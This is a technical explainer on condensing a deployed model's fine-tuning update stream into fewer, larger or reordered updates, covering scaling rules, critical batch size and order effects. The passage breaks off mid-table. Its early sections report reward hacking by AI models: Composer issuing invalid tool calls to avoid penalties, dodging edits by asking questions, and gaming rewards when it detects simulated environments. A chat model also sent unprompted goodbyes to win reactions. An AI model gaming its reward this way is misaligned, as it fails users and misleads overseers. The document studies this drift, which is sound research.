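# Replacing many small fine-tuning updates with fewer, larger or reordered ones

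## How deployed models are updated in small steps, and what condensing the updates means

Most AI models stop learning before the public uses them. A developer trains the model, freezes its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) and releases a successor some months later. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe this as the usual pattern for deployed reinforcement learning systems, which learn nothing more until their performance drops and someone retrains them. A few developers instead collect users' reactions to the current model, train on those reactions, deploy the new version within hours and start again. Each round is an *update cycle*. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, and the series of fine-tuning updates a model receives over its deployment is its *update stream*.

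A model on such a stream can become quite different over half a year, even if no single update changes it much. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how the model's values change over that time, such as what it refuses or whether it stays honest when a lie would please the user. The laboratory could take a copy of the starting model and apply every update in its original size and order. This is called a *reference run*, and it is slow and expensive for a large model. A *condensed run* is meant to reduce the time and expense by replacing the long series with fewer, larger or reordered updates. Whether it gives the same result depends on the arithmetic of training and on how "the same result" is defined.

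### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. One of them, Composer, is an agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on the behavior of its users.

The cycle begins when Cursor's editor logs what people do with the current version's work. From billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) of these interactions, Cursor computes rewards, numbers that represent how well each piece of work served the user. The training program then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Before release, Cursor tests the new version for anything that has become worse, using CursorBench, its own collection of coding tasks, among other tests. If the results are good, the new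 version replaces the old one and the logging starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the training data *on-policy* or nearly so, meaning that the version being trained is also the version that produced the data.

Cursor evaluated the method with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes. With Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles produced these gains, so the change per cycle is unknown, though it must have been small.

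A five-hour cycle allows at most 4.8 updates a day, or about 870 in six months. The actual number is lower if Cursor, which ships "as often as" every five hours, sometimes takes longer or holds back versions that fail the tests. Cursor has a faster cycle for Tab, a smaller model that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Kept up around the clock, that pace would make 12 to 16 cycles a day, or about 2,200 to 2,900 in six months.

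These updates are small only compared with the whole stream. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast recorded a few weeks after that model's launch, that Cursor has to take "very large steps" in its live training. This is probably because, as Cursor's own post explains, user reactions are a noisy signal, and it takes a great many of them to show how the model should change. Cassano expected to shorten the interval between updates at first and lengthen it later, as the model took on longer tasks. The five-hour figure describes the spring of 2026, and much has changed at Cursor since. The company trained Grok 4.5, the successor to Composer 2.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, and the editor itself became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

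### How a live stream drifts

Composer twice learned something that Cursor did not want. Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are short structured commands that open a file or run a program. In one case, Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

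In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit lowered the reward but a clarifying question did not. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Some of this is desirable in a coding assistant, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

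Replies that asked a question scored better on average than risky edits, so each update made such replies a little more likely. A few dozen of these updates would produce the same falling curve even if the model planned nothing, though Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as working these tricks out. In both cases, the drift came from repeatedly applying a reward with a small flaw, not from bad data.

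Something similar happens in chat. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to earn "love" reactions, which users tend to give when they end a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimized version, which sometimes said goodbye to people who were not leaving. Drift can also occur without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, during training in simulated coding sessions, Composer 2 began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team added further rewards to correct emergent behavior of this sort.

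The repairs matter to anyone who wants to replay a stream of updates. If a laboratory pools the data from before and after Cursor changed the editing reward and trains on all of it at once, it may never produce the version of Composer that dodged edits, which is a problem if that is the version it wanted to study.

Research on this question often discusses two other kinds of change. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities or behavior when a model trains on something new. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

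### What happens inside one update

Training starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A *gradient step* moves every weight the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move in one step. Each step usually averages the gradients of a *batch* of B examples, and a larger batch gives a steadier average.

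The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The formula above is the simplest one. Cursor used Adam for Composer 2's reinforcement learning. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each weight's step. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The running averages and a step counter make up the *optimizer state*, which is stored separately from the model's weights.

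An update may consist of one gradient step or many. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a laboratory version of an update stream, in which a small language model shops in a simulated online store by day and trains each night on the attempts that a judge has accepted. Each night's training makes two passes over the recent ones, in at most 40 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Over a year, that could add up to 14,600 steps.

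What the loss measures depends on the kind of training. In *supervised fine-tuning* the model gets a request together with a good answer, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the loss as

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ its target answer, θ the weights and N the number of pairs. If the model gives the target answer a probability of 0.5, that pair adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training therefore pulls the model toward imitating the answers.

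*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Kongsilp's nightly updates combine supervised fine-tuning with DPO. The pairs come from tasks that the model first failed and then got right on a second try.

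In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely, without a target answer. Cursor's explanation of Tab gives an example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could then assign 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. That is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward learns to show nothing when p is lower. The real reward is more complicated, but it had that effect. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed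 (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the drop was mostly in suggestions that people would have rejected.

### Merging, stretching and reordering

Condensing updates is unnecessary for a very small model. Kongsilp ran 127 separate streams, some a year long in simulated time, in about 1,300 hours on single graphics processors. But most of those runs used a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion, about 1,700 times as many. A laboratory updating a model of that size would very much want to replace 870 updates with 26, one for each week.

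A model with a single weight can show the three basic operations. Suppose the stream holds four updates, from batches of equal size, with gradients 2, 1, 3 and 2. With plain gradient steps at a learning rate of η = 0.001, the reference run lowers the weight by 0.001 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.008.

*Merging* pools the four batches and takes one step on the combined data. The average gradient is 2, so at the same learning rate the weight falls by only 0.002. This is a quarter of the distance covered by four separate steps, although the merged run uses all the same data.

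*Taking larger steps* means raising η. At η = 0.004 the merged step lowers the weight by the full 0.008, which is why merging and larger steps usually go together. A laboratory can also take larger steps without merging, for example by taking two steps at η = 0.002 on only the first and third batches. The *cumulative learning rate*, the sum of the learning rates of all steps taken, is again 0.004, as in the reference run. But the weight falls by 0.002 × (2 + 3) = 0.010, because the two skipped batches happened to have smaller gradients.

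*Reordering* keeps every update but changes the sequence, often by grouping similar data. If each day of a month's logs mixes coding requests with complaints about refusals, a laboratory might train on all the coding requests first and then on all the complaints. In the one-weight example, reordering doesn't change the final weight, because 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 gives the same sum in any order.

But the example treats the four gradients as fixed. In a real run, each gradient after the first depends on the weights left by the previous update, so all three operations change the gradients themselves. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the later data came from later versions of the model, which a condensed run may never produce.

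A single update can also determine the outcome of a whole stream. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, a run's score fell to 0 after the model learned, on the first night, from one failed attempt that a polite customer had seemed to approve. That attempt might well have done no harm if it had been pooled with two weeks of better lessons. The condensed run would then have scored higher than the stream it was supposed to reproduce.

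### Three meanings of "the same values"

The most literal meaning is that both runs end with the same weights. Even two reference runs on identical data can end with different weights. Computers round off after each addition, so A + B + C and C + B + A can differ in the last digits, and billions of operations amplify the difference, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explained in the Sequoia Capital podcast. Models like Composer 2 are especially sensitive because each layer sends every token to a few specialist subnetworks, eight out of 384 in Dzhulgakov's example, and a discrepancy in the fifth decimal place can send a token to a different one. Engineers can force every sum into a fixed order, but the system may then run two or three times slower. Identical weights also aren't necessary for identical behavior. For example, swapping two units inside a network,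 along with all their connections, moves every weight involved but leaves the output the same.

A more practical meaning is that both models give the same answers on a fixed set of value tests, such as several hundred questions about deception, refusals and conflicts of interest. Laboratories have the resources to run such tests, and most comparisons will probably rely on them, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to ask. The version of Composer that avoided risky edits might have answered every question about honesty correctly, because the sign of trouble was a falling edit rate. Models may also behave differently when they are tested. Cassano said that Cursor's model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then tries tricks to raise its reward in the simulated one.

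In the strictest sense, condensing the updates means that both models respond alike to situations no test anticipated and to further training, such as the same next month of updates. Even identical weights do not guarantee this, since two runs can reach the same weights with different optimizer states and so take different next steps. The requirement matters in practice for a model trained on a live stream, because its updates continue.

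In Kongsilp's longer runs, models with fairly similar scores later moved far apart. On day 14, four of the five models that learned from customers' reactions scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 on a shopping exam, not far below the 62 to 63 of models that learned from the true outcome of each purchase. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the models that learned from outcomes still averaged about 62. The exam measured shopping, not values, and the two groups kept learning from different feedback after day 14, which may account for the whole gap. Testing whether the models already differed on day 14 in some way the exam did not detect would require giving both groups identical feedback from day 15 on.

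## Taking fewer and larger steps on the same data

Training steps are easiest to merge when all the data exist before training starts and come from a single distribution, so that every batch is a random sample from the same pool. For example, a laboratory might shuffle six months of logs into one file. Real data streams are harder because users' requests change over time and later feedback comes from later versions of the model. A merging method that fails on the shuffled file is therefore unlikely to work on a real stream.

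### Small steps follow a curve

Each gradient step moves the weights in a straight line. As the steps get smaller, the path approaches a smooth curve called the *gradient flow*:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and t for training time, measured by the cumulative learning rate. A step with learning rate η moves the model forward by about η units of t, so ten steps at η = 0.01 and twenty steps at η = 0.005 both reach t = 0.1. Two runs with the same cumulative learning rate end up close together if both take small enough steps.

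To see how small the steps must be for one larger step to replace them, take a model with one weight θ and the loss ½(θ−θ*)², where θ* is the best value. The gradient is the error, θ−θ*, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1−η. Ten steps multiply it by (1−η)¹⁰, and one step with ten times the learning rate multiplies it by 1−10η.

| η | Error left after ten steps | Error left after one step of 10η | Error left on the smooth curve |
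|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.3 | 0.028 | −2 | 0.050 |

At η = 0.01, merging the ten steps makes almost no difference. At 0.1, the merged step lands exactly on the best value, while the reference run would still have more than a third of its error. The merged run is therefore a poor approximation of the reference run, even though its error is lower. At 0.3, the merged step overshoots and ends up on the other side of the best value, twice as far away as it began. If the laboratory repeats the step, the error goes to 4, then −8, and keeps growing without limit.

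In a real network with many weights, the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. If the loss in some direction is ½h(θ−θ*)², where h is the *curvature*, the same arithmetic applies with ηh in place of η. The three rows of the table can then describe a single model trained at η = 0.01, in three directions with curvatures of 1, 10 and 30. Merging ten steps into one gives nearly the same result in the first direction, where the model learns slowly. In the second, the merged step reaches the minimum too early, and in the third, where the model learns fastest, it overshoots and ends farther from the minimum than it started.

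### The linear rule for plain gradient steps

So far the gradient has been exact, but a batch's gradient depends on which examples it contains. Let g be the average gradient over the pool and σ² the variance of single examples' gradients around it. Averaging B examples reduces the variance to σ²/B. One step at learning rate η then moves the weight by −ηg on average, with a variance of η²σ²/B.

If g hardly changes over K steps, the movements add up, and so do the variances:

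- K steps at (η, B) have mean −Kηg and variance K × η²σ²/B = Kη²σ²/B.
- One step at (Kη, KB) has mean −Kηg and variance (Kη)²σ²/(KB) = Kη²σ²/B.

Under the *linear scaling rule*, when the batch grows K-fold, the learning rate should grow K-fold too, so that one large step matches the K small steps it replaces. The large batch must pool the data from all K small batches. If a laboratory instead trains on only every tenth batch at ten times the learning rate, the mean movement of the weights stays the same but the variance is ten times too large.

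Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, justified the rule by comparing the equations for k small steps and one large step. The results match if the gradient stays nearly the same throughout the k steps, which they called a strong assumption. They tested the rule on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the plain method above) with momentum. Merging 32 batches of 256 images into one batch of 8,192 did not reduce accuracy. The training curves also matched closely, which is more useful for reproducing the path of training as well as its end point.

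The rule failed early in training, when the network changes quickly, so Goyal and colleagues had to raise the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. It also failed with batches beyond about 8,000 images, where accuracy fell rapidly. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) describes a similar threshold in other image classifiers, some of which began to oscillate wildly. These networks settled down once the learning rate fell, but they never reached the best accuracy. So reducing the step size later may not repair the damage from an overshoot.

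### The square-root rule for Adam

Language models mostly train with Adam or AdamW, for which the linear rule is usually wrong. Leaving out some small corrections, Adam works like this:

m ← β₁m + (1−β₁) × gradient

v ← β₂v + (1−β₂) × gradient²

θ ← θ − η × m/√v

The decay settings β₁ and β₂ control how quickly past gradients fade from the running averages m and v. When the noise is much larger than g, as it often is with small batches, v settles near σ²/B, so dividing by √v amounts to multiplying by √B/σ. Over many steps, each step adds an average movement of −η√B·g/σ and a variance of η².

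If we merge K steps into one, with a batch K times as large and a new learning rate η′, the merged step moves the weight by −η′√(KB)·g/σ on average, with variance η′². The K original steps together move it by −Kη√B·g/σ on average, with variance Kη². Both the mean and the variance match when η′ = √K × η. The larger batch reduces the gradient noise, so Adam divides by a smaller number and the average step grows by a factor of √K at the same learning rate. Matching the original steps requires a factor of K, so the learning rate has to grow by the remaining √K.

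In this regime, the sum of the squared learning rates measures how much training Adam has done. Four steps at η = 0.00001 therefore do the same amount of training as one merged step at 0.00002, even though their cumulative learning rate is 0.00004. Matching the cumulative learning rate instead would make the merged step twice as large as it should be.

If g is much larger than the noise, √v is about the size of g, so each step moves the weight by about η whatever the batch size. One step that replaces K steps then needs a learning rate of Kη. The right learning-rate rule for Adam therefore depends on how noisy the gradients are.

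Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived the square-root rule formally and included the decay settings. For a K-fold merge, they set

η′ = √K × η, β₁′ = 1 − K(1−β₁), β₂′ = 1 − K(1−β₂)

and divide by √K the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. The purpose of the new decay settings is to make the averages cover the same amount of data as before. With β₁ = 0.9, a common value, m covers roughly the last ten steps. A tenfold merge puts all of that data into one batch, and β₁′ reaches zero. Beyond that, the formula gives a negative number, because a single merged step already averages over more data than the original optimizer remembered. (With β₂ = 0.999, the limit for v is a thousandfold merge.)

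Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, proposed a different rule for AdamW. It uses the same √K for the learning rate but sets β′ = 1 − √K(1−β) for both decay settings and multiplies the weight decay, AdamW's gradual shrinking of the weights, by √K. It allows a hundredfold merge at β₁ = 0.9.

| Merge factor K | η′ for SGD | η′ for Adam | β₁′, Malladi and colleagues | β₁′, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues |
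|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4η | 2η | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10η | 3.2η | 0 | 0.68 |
| 33 | 33η | 5.7η | −2.3 (impossible) | 0.43 |
| 100 | 100η | 10η | −9 (impossible) | 0 |

Replacing 870 five-hourly updates with 26 weekly ones is a 33-fold merge, which the rule meant to preserve the path of training does not allow at β₁ = 0.9. The alternative rule, from Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, allows it but is meant to preserve only a bound on the final loss and the relative speeds of the averages and the weights. They wrote that they were not trying to keep the whole course of training unchanged. They saw no reason in principle to prefer either rule, though theirs did better in their tests on a language model with 160 million weights.

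### The equation behind both rules

Both derivations assumed that g stays constant. A *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) drops this assumption by adding continuous random motion to the gradient flow. For SGD with one weight, it is

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) × σ dW

where dW is a random push whose variance equals the time elapsed. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B. Multiplying both by K leaves the equation unchanged, and that is the linear rule again. Malladi and colleagues found the corresponding equations for Adam, which stay the same under the square-root rule.

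*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) supplied the mathematical foundation for using the SDE to describe actual training, which moves in jumps. It proved that the SDE is a *weak approximation* of SGD. For any smooth measurement of the weights that doesn't grow too fast, the average over many training runs differs from the SDE's average by at most Cη at every step up to a fixed time, where C is a constant that does not depend on η.

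The chance that a model refuses a request is normally a smooth function of its weights, so in principle the guarantee could cover a model's values. But the guarantee concerns averages over many runs, and a single merged run may end far from a single original run. Nobody knows C for a real network, and it could be enormous. For Adam, Malladi and colleagues bound the difference between the original and merged runs by C(1+K)η², so the permitted error grows with the merge factor.

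The guarantee also doesn't show that the noise term matters at the step sizes people use, because the gradient flow, which has no noise, already approximates SGD with an error proportional to η (Ankirchner and Perko, 2024). Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) give better evidence that it matters in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*. They trained an image classifier at one learning rate with and without noise. Ordinary SGD reached 89.4% test accuracy, exact gradients with artificial noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%, and exact gradients alone reached 75.5%. Merging batches without raising the learning rate also reduces the noise, so it can change what a network learns as well as how fast it learns.

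Li and colleagues also tested the SDE by simulating it with smaller and smaller steps and amplified noise. For a network trained with batches of 128 and η = 0.8, the simulation followed real training closely. With batches of 1,024 and η = 6.4, which merges eight steps into one under the linear rule, the simulation settled on a different path from the real run. The SDE no longer described training with steps this large, and the linear rule failed at the same point.

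Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues argue that keeping an SDE's form does not preserve the path, since a run with a K-fold learning rate moves K times as fast per step whatever the batch size. This is less of a problem for a condensed run, which is supposed to move faster per step and should be compared with the original after equal amounts of data, when the difference in speed cancels. Their other objections are more serious. They argue that Malladi and colleagues' equations are accurate mainly near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small compared with the noise. They also note that the rule changes the starting value of one of Adam's rescaled averages, which matters if a run inherits its optimizer state.

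In Malladi and colleagues' own experiments, the square-root rule worked fairly well. On a small image collection, going from batches of 256 to 8,192 changed test accuracy by at most 3 points. In larger tests, the gap was at most 1.5 points for images and 0.5 in perplexity for language models. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token.)

### The critical batch size

There is a limit to useful merging even with the right rule. Once a batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, adding more examples hardly improves it, and the curvature of the loss sets a maximum step size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out the learning rate that reduces the loss most in one SGD step:

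η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise is the *gradient noise scale*. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across individual examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

Suppose B_noise is 1,000 and the reference run uses batches of 100 at the best learning rate, η_max/11. For a tenfold merge, the linear rule gives 0.91 η_max, but the best value is 0.5 η_max. The linear rule's step still lowers the loss, but only barely, because it is just under twice the best size, and any step more than twice the best size raises the loss. For a hundredfold merge, the rule gives 9.1 η_max and the best value is 0.91 η_max, so the merged run diverges.

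The *critical batch size*, which McCandlish and colleagues defined through the trade-off between steps and examples, marks this turning point. A run at this batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples to reach a given loss. A condensed run has no extra examples, so with very large batches it ends before reaching the reference run's loss.

In their tests on images, games and text, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude on OLMo, a family of modern open language models with 1 and 7 billion weights. This may be because the noise scale's derivation assumes SGD and equal curvature in every direction. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical size directly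 by continuing training from saved versions of the models with several batch sizes, adjusting the learning rate by the square-root rule. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

A laboratory planning a condensed run could use the same method, branching off from the deployed model and trying several merge factors on a short stretch of the stream. It would have to repeat the test now and then, because a merge factor that is safe while feedback pushes the model in many directions may be too large after the reward changes, when most examples push the same way and the average gradient grows.

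Most of the other recent measurements also come from *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text:

- *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit for a model with 302 million weights in which the critical batch size grows as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Four times the data therefore allows batches about twice as large.
- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate grew as B^0.56, slightly faster than the square-root rule predicts. The lowest loss varied by less than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by less than 0.004 up to 2 million.
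- Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, analyzed 246 pretraining runs with AdamW and found that the best batch size grows as D^0.57. McCandlish and colleagues' formula implies that a batch of one always makes the best use of the data, which conflicts with results for AdamW.

Schaipp's result means that a condensed run can reach a lower loss than the reference run if the reference run's batches were too small. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns training efficiency, from the optimal batch size, which concerns the final model's performance. A laboratory here wants to copy the reference run, including its inefficiencies, so neither batch size is quite what it needs to know.

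The closest evidence to a live update stream comes from reinforcement learning. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports training language models on batches of 64 to 4,096 prompts, with eight answers to each. When the learning rate was scaled with the square root of the batch size, the learning curves for 64 to 1,024 prompts nearly coincided when plotted against the amount of data, but those for the largest batches did not. Raising the batch size from 128 to 256 without changing the learning rate slowed progress. Merging 16 updates into one can therefore work in at least one such setting, but those models kept producing new answers as they learned, which is not possible when replaying old logs.

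Reinforcement learning may also need different merge factors at different times. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning generally uses much smaller batches than pretraining, and treats the early and late phases of training differently. If the useful batch size grows over a run, as it did for OLMo, a laboratory could merge few updates at first and more later. Merrill and colleagues tried increasing the batch size in pretraining, doubling it twice during the run. Their model took 43% fewer steps than a small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower training loss, 2.543 against 2.549.

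### Equal loss without equal behavior

All these experiments evaluated the rules by loss, perplexity, accuracy or learning curves. None tested whether the model from the merged run refused the same requests or was equally honest under pressure.

Merrill and colleagues' results show that even ordinary performance measures can disagree. Their run with growing batches had a lower training loss than the small-batch run, but it was slightly worse at predicting the correct answers to standard test questions. Measured in bits per byte, where lower is better, the small-batch run scored 1.000, the run with growing batches 1.008, and a run with large batches from the start 1.019. These differences are small and may be partly chance.

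Changes in a model's values could be much harder to detect from the loss, which is an average over all tokens. Suppose the probability of the expected word falls from 0.9 to 0.33 on one token in a thousand. The loss on that token rises by about 1, so the average rises by about 0.001. A refusal often depends on the first few words of a reply, so a model could stop refusing some rare kind of request without the average loss changing by more than this. The 0.01 tolerance that Merrill and colleagues used is ten times as large.

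## Why the order of two updates changes the result

Each gradient after the first depends on the weights that the previous update produced. Swapping two updates changes the weights each one starts from, so the model can end up with different final weights after training on the same data. The scaling rules for merged steps, however, add gradients together as if they were fixed.

### The bracket

Suppose A is a batch of coding requests and B a batch of complaints about refusals. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the starting weights θ₀. A plain gradient step on A followed by one on B gives

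θ_AB = θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B(θ₀ − η g_A)

where the last term contains B's gradient at the weights that the step on A left behind. For a small step, a Taylor expansion approximates this gradient by its value at θ₀ plus a correction for the move:

g_B(θ₀ − η g_A) = g_B − η H_B g_A + terms of order η²

H_B is the *Hessian* of B's loss, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. For a model with one weight, it is simply the curvature h. The product H_B g_A is therefore the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weights move along A's gradient. Putting the correction back into the first equation, and doing the same for the opposite order, gives

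θ_AB = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A + terms of order η³

θ_BA = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B + terms of order η³

The parts proportional to η are identical, so they cancel when we subtract:

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³

The vector H_B g_A − H_A g_B is called the *bracket*, or Lie bracket, of the two updates. It measures the difference between how a step on A changes B's gradient and how a step on B changes A's. If the two changes are equal, the bracket is zero and the order matters only through the smaller terms. The effect of a single swap scales with η², so halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter.

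Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived this term for two successive training steps. He noted that the bracket is probably close to zero when both batches come from the same task, because their gradients tend to be similar, and probably large when the data change sharply. This is one reason why updates from a shuffled log file are easier to condense than updates from a live stream, where one week's requests may differ greatly from the next week's.

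### What a merged step leaves out

Under the linear scaling rule, one merged step on both batches ends at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B). The sequence A, B ends η² H_B g_A away from that point, and the sequence B, A ends η² H_A g_B away from it. A laboratory might hope that these differences cancel if the order in the stream was random anyway. But the average over the two orders still differs from the merged step:

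average of θ_AB and θ_BA − merged step = (η²/2)(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) = (η²/2) ∇⟨g_A, g_B⟩

Here ⟨g_A, g_B⟩ is the *inner product* of the gradients, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is positive when a small step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other, and negative when the step raises it. The plus sign in front of the gradient means that sequential steps drift slightly toward weights where the inner product is larger. Merging the updates removes this drift, even if the laboratory has shuffled the data well.

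Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, used the same expansion to explain Reptile, their method for finding starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. Reptile takes k gradient steps on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way toward the result, then repeats with another task. On average, the k steps contain k times the ordinary gradient plus an agreement term with a coefficient of ηk(k−1)/2. At k = 1 the agreement term vanishes and Reptile becomes ordinary joint training. Relative to the ordinary gradient, the term grows as η(k−1)/2, so merging 33 updates into one leaves out 32 times as much of it as merging two.

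An example in the Reptile paper shows what the missing term can do. Each task is to learn a sine wave with random height and phase. These waves average to zero everywhere, so joint training can only teach the network to output a flat line. A network trained with Reptile also outputs roughly a flat line at first, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points of a new wave, it reproduces the whole wave. The two networks are hard to tell apart by their outputs before those steps, but they respond very differently to further training, so they don't have "the same values" in the strictest of the three senses. Reptile is designed to build up this effect over many tasks, though, and the expansion holds only when ηk is small, so an ordinary series of updates may show much less of it.

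The drift also has a more general form. A training run with finite steps behaves as if its loss included a penalty on large gradients, as Barrett and Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the penalty for one pass through a dataset in m batches. If the steps are small enough, the average result over all possible orders lies close to the gradient flow of a modified loss:

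modified loss = C + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇C_k‖²

C is the average loss over all the data, and ‖∇C_k‖ is the length of the gradient on batch k. For the same average gradient, this penalty is larger when the batches' gradients differ more, so it favors weights where those gradients are similar. One merged step penalizes only the length of the average gradient. Smith and colleagues found that explicitly adding the penalty to the loss could improve test accuracy at small learning rates. They also called their assumption that mη is small extreme, since a full pass usually has a great many batches.

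Whether the sequential run or the merged run "drifts" depends on what they are compared with. According to Dherin's calculation for joint training, the merged step is the one biased relative to the smooth curve of the gradient flow, toward weights where the gradients conflict. The gap between the two runs is the same whichever comparison is used.

Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, pointed out that the linear scaling rule reproduces only the first-order part of a sequence and ignores this alignment of gradients. Their method, GradAlign, restores the drift by computing each batch's gradient at slightly displaced weights, and all batches can still run in parallel. For a merged step that replaces two, a similar correction would compute B's gradient after half a step on A and A's gradient after half a step on B, then apply both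 from the original weights. To second order, this gives the average of the two orders. It requires four gradients instead of two, computed in two successive rounds because the displaced weights depend on the gradients at the original weights. Merging two batches this way therefore takes as long as the two steps it replaces. Larger merges also need only two rounds, so they save waiting time, but the correction cannot recover the order in which the stream's updates arrived.

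### One swap, twenty pairs and two blocks

A model with one weight shows how these small differences add up. Let A's loss be ½θ² and B's loss ½(θ−1)². Both have curvature 1, and their best values are 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, a step on A turns θ into 0.9θ, and a step on B turns it into 0.9θ + 0.1. The two orders then give

A then B: 0.81θ + 0.10

B then A: 0.81θ + 0.09

Swapping the two updates changes the result by 0.01, whatever the starting weight. The formula gives the same value, because the bracket is θ − (θ−1) = 1 and η² is 0.01.

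With more steps, the size of the effect depends on how the updates are arranged. The next table compares two arrangements of k steps on A and k steps on B. In the alternating runs, swapping A and B within every pair changes ABAB… to BABA…, while in the block runs, swapping the whole blocks changes A…AB…B to B…BA…A.

| Steps on each (k) | Shift, alternating | Shift, two blocks | Bracket formula for the blocks, k²η² |
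|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.424 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.052 | 0.772 | 4.00 |

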